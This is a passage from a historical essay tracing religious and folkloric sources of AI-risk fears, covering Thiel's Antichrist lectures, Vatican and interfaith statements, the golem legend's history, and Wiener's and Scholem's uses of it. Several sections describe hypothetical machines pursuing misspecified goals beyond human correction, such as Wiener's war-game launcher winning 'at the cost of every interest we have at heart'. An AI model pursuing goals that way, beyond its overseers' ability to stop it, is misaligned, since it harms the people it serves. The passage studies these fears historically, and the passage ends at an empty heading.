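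Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg appear in this scheme as "legionnaires", who mean well but help to build the treaties and regulations that a tyrant would later need. Yudkowsky is an awkward choice because Thiel once funded him, as Gizmodo points out. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in Nashville Thiel also accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to increase their own popularity. He said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". By Thiel's reasoning, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would also be helping the Antichrist, as would Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Musk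 had supported him.

Thiel also has a secular complaint about the pope, one that can be judged right or wrong without Revelation. In *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, Bär explains it as the claim that moral authorities such as the Vatican slow democracies down in their competition with China, while authoritarian states carry on without restraint.

### Replies to Thiel

Several critics answer that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits anyone who would regulate his investments. *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, wrote the week before the Rome lectures that his Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". It also accused him of wanting a wealthy elite to replace democracy and guard humanity against the Antichrist's arrival (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Italian evangelical theologian Leonardo De Chirico makes a similar charge in *The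 Antichrist?* (Evangelicals Now, 2026), describing Thiel as mixing talk of the last days with "post-democratic and plutocratic" politics. The Catholic universities first associated with the Rome lectures later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

Others turn the accusation back on Thiel. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, an account of the Nashville lectures for a Baptist news service, argues that Thiel made a good case for himself as a candidate. He has a fortune of $40 billion and political influence, his technology helps the state watch its citizens, and he believes he understands what will save civilization. This is fair as satire, but like the original accusation, it relies on a description too loose to identify anyone, since it fits both the regulator and the billionaire.

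Thiel told readers of *First Things* that the Antichrist interests him mostly "because nobody else is talking about it". In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow calls this untrue and points to an academic "cottage industry" on the restrainer in Paul's letter. The American pastors who preach about the Antichrist and AI are further evidence against Thiel's claim.

Lichtenberg thinks the theology may be sincere but objects that it ends the debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation on its merits once its supporters are accused of serving the Antichrist. At the end of Solovyov's story, Lichtenberg recalls, the Antichrist offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, and most Christians accept. Then an elder of the Orthodox remnant asks him what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. Solovyov's test is about faith, not a ruler's policy on technology,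 and a pope could pass it easily.

The argument also has a political weakness. The slogan "one world or none" dates from 1946, and in the eighty years since, the world has neither united under one government nor destroyed itself. Governments signed treaties that limited nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world state. A treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI might need more intrusive inspections than those treaties did, and Thiel can reasonably worry about who would run them. But he needs to show that such a treaty would lead to a global tyranny, and the Cold War suggests that it need not.

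None of this is evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. The prediction could be true even if measures against superintelligence would help a tyrant. Thiel and people like Yudkowsky disagree about whether extinction or tyranny is more likely or worse.

### Christian objections without a timetable

Many Christians object to AI without linking it to biblical prophecy. N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar and former bishop of Durham, took a question on his podcast from a listener who feared that superintelligence threatened humanity's existence. She compared its development to the Tower of Babel and asked whether her faith was too weak. According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), Wright recalled the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s and said that the great powers had agreed to prevent one.

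His co-host then asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm. Wright called the Antichrist "a very American question" and connected it with dispensationalism, a way of reading the Bible that divides history into eras and looks for signs of the last one. He said Britain has almost none of it, and that a lecture Thiel gave in Oxford drew much less interest than his American talks. Wright bases his own objection on Genesis, where God makes human beings responsible for the world. In his view, they should refuse to hand that responsibility over to a machine, and he would presumably say the same about a perfectly safe one.

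*Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, relationships and a desire for truth, whereas AI only performs tasks. It concludes that people remain responsible for what AI does and that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also says that the "existential risk" some researchers see in AI deserves serious attention, but it discusses this risk under the heading of war, not of the last days.

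It also warns against idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of Psalm 115 because AI can speak, or at least seems to, and it cites the verse about the speaking image from the preachers' favorite chapter of Revelation. It argues that people who worship something they have made are really worshipping themselves, and it doesn't suggest that the Revelation verse is coming true.

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has made AI a main theme. His first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching called *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the conditions of industrial workers. The date links AI to industrialization, as a new source of power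 that the church wants used justly. Wagman (2026) describes the letter as a call to disarm AI and regulate it in the service of humanity. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the pope at its launch and acknowledged that AI companies have incentives that can conflict with "doing the right thing".

Jewish and Muslim authorities have joined the Vatican in this kind of objection. In January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched three years earlier. So did the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose president is the Muslim jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah. Under the Rome Call's principles, AI systems should be transparent, inclusive, impartial, reliable and secure, and someone should always be responsible for them. Islam has its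 own deceiver of the last days, the Dajjal, and Jewish tradition has the golem, but the Rome Call mentions neither. The endorsements show that leading figures in both religions can worry about AI without invoking the end of the world, though one joint declaration can't represent either religion as a whole.

### Sermons that follow the news

Religious fear of AI exists, but in the cases where we know what led preachers to discuss the subject, they were mostly responding to someone else. Hutchinson told Higgins that his sermon came from questions the congregation was asking. Wright was answering a listener who already feared superintelligence. If religious fear were the source of the secular fear, one would expect preachers to have spoken first, or at least to have raised the subject themselves.

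Endtime Ministries, an American organization that matches the news to prophecy, also starts with secular warnings and then turns to religious themes. Its *AI's Power to Destroy National Governments* begins with a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI might soon be able to launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and then turns to global government. Its *The Race to Build a God?* opens with Mark Zuckerberg's warning against leaving AI in a few powerful hands, and compares the race to build AI with Lucifer's rebellion in Isaiah. Even Thiel's lectures are a reaction to people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

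The earliest example here is John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician who defends Christianity in public debates. He discussed Revelation and AI in an interview that Mind Matters published as *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. But the interview also covered superintelligence, which Good had described in print some sixty years earlier, and Alan Turing had spoken of machines taking control before that. An older sermon about thinking machines may still be found, and it would matter if someone like Turing or Good could have heard it.

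Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches theology and studies the ethics of technology at Saint John's School of Theology and Seminary in Minnesota, explained to the BBC why believers might take up a secular warning about AI. When people in Silicon Valley say there is a 10 or 15 percent chance that AI will destroy everyone, she said, listeners feel they have lost control. In her account, prophecy makes this fear easier to live with because believers can see events as part of God's plan and ask how to be on the side of good.

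A religious heritage may also strengthen the fear of AI or spread it to people who never read about technology, so it could still be what gives the idea of AI catastrophe its appeal. But the same heritage led Thiel to fear the regulators and Wright to tell a frightened listener about the 1950s. Hutchinson has noticed that engineers can also influence the church. He told Higgins that the more doom people outside the church predict, the more his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right".

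## When the golem became dangerous

Čapek likened his robots to the golem, and people now often compare AI to it too. Dauber, in Sapir (2023), proposes that "artificial" plus "intelligence" plus "Jewish" equals golem, but concedes that in Yiddish a *goylem* can be someone with no intelligence at all. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* describes the golem as a clay servant from a "centuries-old" legend who eventually "spins out of control".

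The parts of that story differ greatly in age. The figure made of earth is ancient, the word on its forehead is medieval, and the loss of control is later than both. If Jews had told the whole story since antiquity, it would be the best candidate for a religious source of the fear that machines will escape their makers.

### A body without a soul

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker recalls how God saw his *galmi*. Translators often render this as "shapeless mass" or "embryo", according to Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*. The rabbis of the Talmud, the great collection of Jewish law and legend from late antiquity, used "golem" for anything unformed. Gershom Scholem, the leading twentieth-century historian of Jewish mysticism, traces these uses in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. The earliest golem is Adam, the first human being, whom God made. In one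 rabbinic legend about the first twelve hours of his existence, he is a golem, meaning a body without a soul. In another, he sees all the generations to come while still in this state.

The Talmud also contains a story about an artificial man, though nobody called such a creature a golem until much later. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man and, when he doesn't answer, gets rid of him by saying, "Are you one of the companions? Return to your dust." The next story is about two rabbis who studied the rules of creation every Friday, made a calf and ate it. The editors offer these stories as evidence that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rava's man frightens nobody, and his only defect is that he can't talk.

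### Virgin soil and the alphabet

Medieval Jews looked for Rava's method in *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation"), a short and obscure work in which God makes the world by combining Hebrew letters. At the end of the book, Abraham repeats what God did. Scholars disagree sharply about the book's age, but YIVO, a Jewish research institute, dates it to the third or fourth century.

The Hasidei Ashkenaz, a movement of Jewish pietists in Germany in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, developed this into a ritual and were the first to use "golem" as the regular name for the creature. One member, Eleazar of Worms, left detailed instructions. The mystic kneads virgin soil from a mountain with pure water and recites a pattern of letters while shaping each limb. To bring the figure to life, he combines each letter of God's four-letter name with each letter of the alphabet. In other versions, the participants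 walk around the figure as if dancing. To undo their work, they walk the opposite way and recite everything backwards.

These golems did no work. Bilski explains in *Jewish Mysticism* that the mystics cared more about the procedure than about any use for the golem, and returned it to lifeless matter as soon as it came to life. Scholem thought they regarded the rite as symbolic, an ecstatic experience at the end of a course of study. Moshe Idel agrees in *Golems and God* that nobody emphasized practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth century, but he takes the mystics' belief in their own powers more literally.

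His best example is Isaac of Acre, a kabbalist (Jewish mystic) at the end of the thirteenth century, who held that a golem's abilities depended on its maker's spiritual perfection. Most people, including Rava, could give a golem only an animal soul, but the prophet Jeremiah had risen high enough to make a man who spoke and reasoned. Isaac therefore saw a more intelligent golem as a greater achievement, with no added risk.

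According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, medieval recipes for making a golem included warnings that even small errors could have grave consequences. That danger came from performing a powerful rite badly and had little to do with what the golem might do afterwards.

### The golem that asked to be unmade

Jeremiah's golem comes from a Hebrew tale that Idel dates to between the eighth and the eleventh centuries. Judah ben Barzillai of Barcelona quoted part of the text in the early twelfth century, so it can't have been written much later. The tale also includes a parable about a king, as older rabbinic writings often did, and contains no medieval philosophical vocabulary.

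In the tale, Jeremiah studies *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years with Ben Sira, his son in medieval legend, until a man appears before them. His forehead bears three Hebrew words from the tenth chapter of Jeremiah, usually translated as "the Lord God is truth". The man is holding a knife and uses it to scrape the first letter, aleph, off *emet* ("truth"), leaving *met* ("dead").

When Jeremiah asks why he did this, the man replies with a parable. People admired a builder so much that they made him their king, but later deserted him for others who had learned his trade. In the same way, the man says, every creature accepted God as king because God made the world. If Jeremiah and Ben Sira can do what God did, people will abandon God and turn to them. When they ask what to do, he tells them to reverse the procedure. They do, and he turns to dust and ashes.

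This warning against making artificial people is roughly a thousand years old, the earliest in the golem tradition. Scholem and Idel agree that it concerns false worship. In a version from the circle of Judah the Pious, a leader of the Hasidei Ashkenaz, the golem tells his makers never to create a man again, or the world will repeat what happened in the generation of Enosh, which Jewish tradition blames for the first idolatry. The golem is wise and harmless. He sees the problem before the prophet does, and he helps to destroy himself instead of revolting.

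Scholem also thought the words left on the forehead, which can be read as "the Lord God is dead", anticipated Nietzsche. Idel objects that the first builder in the parable doesn't die but loses his following. On Idel's reading, "truth" is a name of God and "dead" refers to the creature, who is about to crumble. This fits the story better, since nobody in it doubts that God exists.

The warning may have reached Jews from outside. Idel compares it with a story in *Nabatean Agriculture*, an Arabic book associated with Ibn Wahshiyya, who wrote on magic around the tenth century. In it, a sorcerer makes a man who cannot speak or think but lives for a year without food. The king forbids him to make another, because doing so might corrupt the faith of the masses. Idel argues that either the Hebrew author borrowed from this story or both authors used an older source.

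Not all Jewish mystics accepted the warning, either. One anonymous thirteenth-century kabbalist has Jeremiah conclude that people should study the method to understand God's power but never use it. Isaac of Acre leaves the prohibition out. In *Golem*, Idel argues that the idea of the golem set the Jewish elite apart as people whose knowledge of Hebrew gave them supernatural powers. Since this elite boasted of making golems, it was evidently not much afraid of them.

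### Elijah of Chelm and the growing golem

Golems first appear as servants in the legends of fifteenth-century German Jews. By the seventeenth century, according to the Jewish scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo, everyone was telling such stories. The earliest known account of a dangerous golem is in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet. According to On the Main Line's *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011), the letter appears in the notes to *Sota*, which Johann Christoph Wagenseil published in 1674.

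In Arnold's account, as translated in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*, Polish Jews make a clay man who can't speak but understands orders. He does all kinds of housework but may not leave the house. They write *emet* on his forehead. He starts very small but grows every day until he is larger than anyone else there and "becomes a threat to all those in the house". They then erase the aleph from *emet*, and he collapses into clay.

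Rabbi Elias, however, let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his shoes, and when it bent down he erased the letter. The clay fell on him and crushed him. Historians identify him as Elijah of Chelm, in eastern Poland, who died in 1583.

Arnold's golem never rebels. It obeys its last order, and it kills the rabbi only because it is heavy. It becomes dangerous because it keeps growing while its owner puts off dealing with it. Erasing the aleph also has a new purpose. Jeremiah's golem erased the letter to make a point about God, but Elijah needs to erase it to stop a machine-like servant, and by the time he tries, he can't do it safely. This is the first golem story that closely resembles a modern warning about AI. It contains almost no theology, and Arnold does not suggest that the rabbi dies for imitating God.

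Historians differ slightly on when the change happened. Idel finds the dangerous golem in stories about real people "since the last decades" of the sixteenth century, while Hillel Kieval, whose work Culture.pl summarizes, describes danger as a new motif of the seventeenth. Much of the difference comes from whether one dates the change from Elijah's lifetime or from the documents. Arnold's letter was printed ninety-one years after Elijah's death, long enough for the story to have changed.

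### Emden's version

Elijah's descendants had their own account. Jacob Emden, a prominent rabbi who died in 1776, heard it from his father, Zevi Hirsch Ashkenazi. In Shnayer Leiman's translation in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, Elijah saw the golem growing and "feared that the Golem would destroy the universe". He pulled the name of God from its forehead and it returned to dust, but it scarred his face as he did so.

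In Emden's version the rabbi survives, but he fears something far worse than a threat to one household. Of all the early golem stories, this one comes closest to a fear of extinction. Yet Emden introduces it "as an aside". The question about golems that he and his father took up in their legal writings was whether one could count toward the ten men required for public prayer, and they decided that it could not.

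Arnold's letter predates Emden's writings, but several details count against the possibility that a Christian invented the danger and Jews learned of it from print. Arnold attributes the tale to Polish Jews. Emden heard it from his father, a descendant of Elijah. His version lacks the shoes, the crushed rabbi and the play on *emet* and *met*, which someone borrowing from Arnold would probably have kept. Leiman adds that seventeenth- and eighteenth-century sources credit Elijah with a golem.

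But not all the accounts mention danger. Yehiel Heilprin, a rabbi who died in 1746, recorded only that Elijah was a great kabbalist who had created a man using holy names. We also can't tell from Emden's recollection what his family was saying before 1674. Still, the most likely explanation is that Polish Jews told of a golem that grew too big, and that Arnold and Emden each recorded a version.

In a later Polish story, also given by Culture.pl, Rabbi Dovid Yafa of Drahichyn, in what is now Belarus, is supposed to have made a golem in about 1800 to light the stoves on the Sabbath, when Jews may not kindle fire. He gave it its orders a day in advance, but because of a mistake in one of them, it started a fire that burned down the whole town. Goethe's apprentice made a similar mistake with his broom. The golem story survives as a family tradition, and it is unclear when anyone first told it.

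### What Christian authors added

Cathy Gelbin of the University of Manchester argues that Christian and Romantic authors did much to make the golem menacing, and that they often used it against Jews. She begins before Arnold, with Samuel Brenz, a Jewish convert to Christianity who reportedly attributed golems to Jewish sorcery in a 1614 book. She credits Arnold with the template for the best-known modern versions. In 1714 the Christian orientalist Johann Jakob Schudt gathered the earlier Christian reports and presented the golem as a sign of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". German Romantics took much of their picture of the golem from him.

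Jakob Grimm published Arnold's tale in a magazine in 1808, and four years later his publisher, Achim von Arnim, adapted it in the novella *Isabella of Egypt*. Arnim belonged to a dining club that excluded Jews, Jewish converts to Christianity and the converts' children. In his novella, a Polish rabbi makes a female golem as a double of the heroine. Arnold's golem was dangerous because it was big, but Arnim's has a bad character. Gelbin describes her as deceitful and sexually voracious, in the image of her greedy Jewish maker.

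Gelbin thinks the Romantics projected their own unease about machines and mass production onto Jews. She also connects the mute golem with later antisemitic ideas, such as Richard Wagner's 1850 claim that Jews could only imitate German culture and that their way of speaking proved it. If she is right, what readers now take for an old Jewish fear of golems came partly from Christians' fear of Jews.

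Her case is strong for the nineteenth century but weaker for the seventeenth. She calls the modern tale's supposed descent from old Yiddish folklore "more than uncertain", and she is right that nobody has a Yiddish text to prove it. But the differences between Arnold's and Emden's versions are easier to explain if Jews were already telling the story. Christian writers printed and spread the story of the growing golem, and gave the golem a malice that it lacks in Arnold's letter, but they probably didn't invent the story.

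Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" may have supplied part of the golem legend's later plot. Some Jewish writers in the 1840s suggested that Goethe had based the ballad on the golem. Gelbin leaves that possibility open, but she regards the ballad as an obvious model for those who embellished the legend after him.

### The move to Prague

The most famous golem is attributed to Judah Loew, a rabbi of Prague who died in 1609 and is known as the Maharal. Leiman's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* finds no sign of a golem in Loew's voluminous writings, in those of his contemporaries or disciples, or on his tombstone. Yedidiah Weil, a rabbi born in Prague in 1721, compiled a list of famous golems that includes Elijah's but not Loew's. Enthusiasts have cited a letter dated 1583 in which Loew says that heaven directed him to make a golem, but the Seforim Blog's *The Golem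 of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (2010) calls the letter a notorious twentieth-century forgery.

Scholem supposed that people transferred the tale from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Leiman also thinks it circulated by word of mouth before anyone printed it. For a long time, the earliest known printed version was in Berthold Auerbach's 1837 novel about Spinoza.

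Edan Dekel, a classicist at Williams College, and Gantt Gurley, a Scandinavianist at the University of Oregon, have spent more than twenty years looking for something earlier. Their search began when Gurley read *A Jew*, an 1845 novel by the Danish writer Meïr Aron Goldschmidt, and found a golem story unlike any he knew (Dekel and Gurley 2017, *The Accidental Golem Hunters*). At about the same time, Dekel came across an untitled notice in an 1836 Viennese literary magazine that contained the familiar Prague plot. Most scholars had overlooked both texts.

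Their first article, which Penn Press' *Paul's Pick* summarizes, compares Goldschmidt's version with that of the Viennese editor Ludwig Frankl. They argue that the tale began with various rabbis in various places, then lost nearly all its local detail, and only afterwards was set in Prague. It was easier to attach to Loew once it was no longer tied to a particular rabbi.

In *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, Dekel and Gurley (2025) have since moved the date back again, tracing the Prague golem to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn, a little-known Jewish author. The novel is also the source of two other well-known legends about Loew, in which he tricks a ghost into revealing why children are dying of plague and has a last contest with Death. Kohn could have heard all three from someone in Prague. But a picaresque novel published 225 years after Loew's death is poor evidence of folk memory,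 so Scholem's eighteenth-century date looks more like a guess.

Leopold Weisel, a Jewish physician and folklorist, wrote the version that became standard, in a collection that Gelbin dates to 1846 and the University of Oregon to 1847. In Gurley's telling of the Prague plot, Loew brings the golem to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God. It chops wood and fetches water, and he removes the paper every Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem goes into a frenzy, whereas Arnold's golem had only grown. Loew calms it, tricks it and takes out the paper, then promises never to make another.

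Scholars still disagree about the moral. Gurley told the University of Oregon that the early stories expressed a community's worry about one person with too much power, who uses God's forbidden name and so imitates divine creation. Gelbin reads Weisel, a physician who believed in progress, as an optimist. Weisel's Loew is "a skilled mechanic" who builds an automaton and comes to no harm. In Weisel's darker tale, the philosopher Maimonides kills a student and reassembles the body in a laboratory, where it grows into a horror. Gelbin sees clear signs of *Frankenstein* in this tale, so by the 1840s Jewish storytellers were already borrowing from the modern literature of artificial life.

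### Rosenberg's protector

Many people know the golem as the defender of Prague's Jews. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, an Orthodox rabbi in Warsaw, published a book of stories in which Loew makes a golem to protect Prague's Jews from the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. According to *Golem Revival* (Leviant, 2008), golems in earlier tales did only household chores. Rosenberg's community considered fiction frivolous, so he passed the stories off as the work of Loew's son-in-law. In the foreword, included in Posen Library's *The Golem*, he offers readers a treasure that has been "lying in a library for three hundred years".

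Leiman shows that the hoax fits the history poorly. Rosenberg has Emperor Rudolf II receive Loew in 1573, three years before Rudolf became emperor, but the actual audience took place in 1592. Loew's opponent in the book, Cardinal Johann Sylvester, seems never to have existed. But Rosenberg was writing for readers who had seen blood libels in the 1890s and had good reason to want a protector.

The protector soon became dangerous. Gelbin reports that Chaim Bloch plagiarized Rosenberg's stories and that Paul Wegener's 1920 film *The Golem, How He Came into the World* largely follows Bloch. In the film, the golem defends the ghetto but also runs amok. In a play H. Leivick wrote at about the same time, a gentle golem has to protect the Jews by force, goes mad and kills two of them, and the community demands its death. The legend of a guardian that turns on its own people therefore combines the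 protective golem of 1909 with the dangerous golem of the 1830s. When Čapek drew on the Prague legend for *R.U.R.* in 1920, its known history was less than ninety years long.

### How old the warning is

The golem tradition contains two separate warnings. The older one, from between the eighth and eleventh centuries, is that people may worship those who can make life. It anticipates religious objections to AI such as the Vatican's concern about idolatry. The later one is about loss of control. The fear that a golem will become too powerful for its maker appears in print in 1674, and the golem's frenzy appears only in the nineteenth century. Describing the golem as an ancient warning about runaway creations therefore dates the later warning too early.

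Medieval authors wrote a great deal about golems, and they warned of mistakes in the ritual and of offenses against God. If they had also feared that the creature might overpower them, they would probably have said so in their instructions. Earlier tales of dangerous golems may still have been lost, since most people who told stories never wrote them down.

The later date doesn't rule out an influence on AI. Norbert Wiener put the golem in the title of a book in 1964, and a legend from 1674 or 1834 could have shaped his thinking as easily as an ancient one. But the story available to him came from Polish Jewish storytellers, German Romantics, a novelist and a Warsaw rabbi with a forged manuscript, and much of it dated from the 1700s or later.

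## What the founders of the field took from religion

Norbert Wiener published *God and Golem, Inc.* in 1964, and a year later Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, named an Israeli computer after the golem of Jewish legend. Both men knew the story, but it is harder to tell whether a religious story ever gave them, or anyone else who shaped ideas about AI, a reason for hope or fear.

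The weakest evidence of religious influence is a religious upbringing. A person may absorb a story that way, but people with the same upbringing come to hold very different beliefs about machines. A story used as an illustration is slightly better evidence, because it shows that the writer had the story in mind, though perhaps only after reaching the conclusion. A stated influence is better still, especially if the person named the source at the time rather than decades later. The strongest evidence is a story that supplies a premise, which can be checked by removing the story and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

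### Wiener's war game and the monkey's paw

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than its programmer. He wrote that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps not until long after it had finished.

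He then imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

The article has not mentioned any fairy tales by this point. Wiener credits only Samuel Butler with predicting that machines might take control, and he next draws a comparison with slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. Wiener supposes that many clever Greek slaves in Rome must have ended up running their owners' affairs.

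Wiener uses the tales when he discusses speed. To prevent a disaster, people need to know what the machine is doing while they can still stop it. Without that knowledge, they are like a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because the brain receives no signals about the position of the limbs. Wiener then recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who would have drowned if he'd needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom. His next example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

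Wiener's other main example is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. Their son then dies in the machinery at his factory, and the company sends them £200 in sympathy. Wiener also lists the tale from the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman frees a genie from a jar. It doesn't fit, because the genie has sworn to kill whoever releases him, which is malice and not an overly literal reading of a request. If Wiener had drawn the idea from these tales, he would probably have chosen them more carefully.

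Wiener's general conclusion is that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This conclusion doesn't depend on any of the stories. It applies whenever a machine works toward a specified goal, the goal leaves out something people care about, and the machine is too fast or complex for them to correct it in time. The war game and the bottle factory meet all three conditions.

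The tales in Wiener's 1960 article are therefore illustrations, and most of them aren't religious. Goethe wrote one and Jacobs another, and both involve magic. Wiener faults the apprentice for not knowing how to stop the broom, though a Christian reader might see his mistake as a sin.

### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener's earlier article makes it unlikely that folklore supplied his premise, though someone who read only his 1964 book might conclude that it did. In the book he tells the stories at length before he reaches the war game. He says magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that people should expect automation to be just as literal. The article isn't proof, since Wiener says in the 1964 preface that he has kept many comments from a book he published in 1950, and he may not have thought of his examples in the order he printed them.

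The book also gives an engineering explanation of why wishes go wrong. People usually get what they want through feedback, checking each intermediate result and turning back if it looks bad. If the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal, they lose the chance to turn back. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. He argues that fail-safe devices don't solve the problem because they only protect against dangers that someone has already recognized. He says people might not recognize a danger of "extermination" until it was upon them.

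The golem has very little to do with the warnings about automation in Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* It comes up once in the chapter on those dangers, when Wiener remarks that a scholar who claimed to build learning machines two hundred years ago would have gone to the Inquisition unless he had a powerful patron, as Rabbi Löw, the golem's legendary maker, had in Emperor Rudolf. On the last page, Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem". The golem doesn't run wild in either passage. Wiener bases his warnings on the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, so the best-known link between the golem and the field's founders isn't evidence that the golem legend made anyone fear machines.

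For much of the book, Wiener applies cybernetics to religious questions, which he admits he will have to force into his framework. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, for example, the Devil plays a game against God, who made him. The contest is pointless if God is all-powerful, but Wiener suggests that it makes sense if God has only very great power and might lose. He asks whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature by looking at game-playing machines, including the checkers program, which had already shown that a maker could lose.

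Wiener does draw on religion in his view of the people who build machines. Medieval Christians condemned sorcery and simony, the sale of church offices and holy powers, because both turned a sacred power to selfish ends. Wiener thinks that people who use automation merely for profit, or to start a nuclear war, commit a modern form of this sin. He especially criticizes "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because they can blame a machine for a terrible decision. But he says the comparison holds "whether we believe or not in God", so an atheist could accept it as a point about responsibility.

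He also gives the old tales some authority. He describes legends, myths and literature as holding "the accumulated common sense of humanity", and says they all present sorcery as dangerous to the sorcerer in this life as well as the next. This suggests that the tales strengthened his confidence in a conclusion he could also defend on other grounds, so his use of them falls somewhere between illustration and stated influence.

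Wiener's upbringing doesn't support a stronger claim. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, recounts from Wiener's autobiography that his agnostic parents hid the family's Jewish origins from him. He learned of them at fifteen, when he heard a teacher ask his father about their supposed descent from the philosopher Maimonides. His father confirmed that the family told this story but doubted it was true.

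Collet nevertheless argues that the golem inspired the founders of cybernetics, who in her view wanted to reproduce themselves by building an artificial mind. Her evidence from Wiener's early life is thin. He compared his domineering father to Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth, and himself to the statue. Collet says he might also have thought of the golem, and suggests he didn't because his family had cut him off from Jewish tradition. That would explain why he doesn't mention the golem in his account of his childhood, but it leaves her with no evidence that the golem was part of that childhood.

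### Scholem's computer at Rehovot

Israel's first computer, WEIZAC, performed its first calculations in 1955 at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, and its successor was complete in 1963. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem suggested that Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, call the new machine Golem Aleph, or "Golem number one". Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

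In his speech on June 17, 1965, Scholem compared the golem of Prague with the new golem, the computer, point by point. The mystics had worked with the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the computer needed only zero and one, a simplification he thought the old kabbalists would have welcomed. The name of God powered the golem of Prague, and electricity powered the computer. Scholem thought the older golem was better looking. It had also grown, whereas engineers expected computers to shrink, and he doubted that it could correct its mistakes, as the computer apparently could. According to Collet, he also named Wiener and John von Neumann, who designed the basic layout of most modern computers, as Rabbi Loew's spiritual descendants.

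In the legend of Elijah of Chelm, the golem was dangerous because it grew, so Scholem had turned the frightening part of the story into a joke about hardware. He joked through most of the speech. He complained that the Weizmann Institute had never funded his proposed "Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic" and had preferred applied mathematics, with its "sinister possibilities". Then he told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

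Later readers have taken that last line seriously. The *Atlanta Jewish Times* article *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* treats the legend as an example of the alignment problem and praises Scholem's foresight. Gelbin reads the naming as optimistic, an attempt to reclaim the golem from the Christian writers who had made it a sign of Jewish decadence, and the tone of the speech supports her. Scholem, a historian, was deliberately using the legend as an illustration. The computer already existed when he proposed the name, so the legend can't have influenced its design, and nothing in the speech suggests that it changed what Pekeris thought about computers.

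The comparison between golems and computers has since started to change the legend. In J. Weekly, a technologist named Goldberg says Rabbi Loew's golem had "a software bug". In his telling, the rabbi told it to fetch water but gave it no rule for stopping, and it flooded his house. This is the plot of Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Goldberg explains with a term from programming.

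### Rabbi Loew's descendants at MIT

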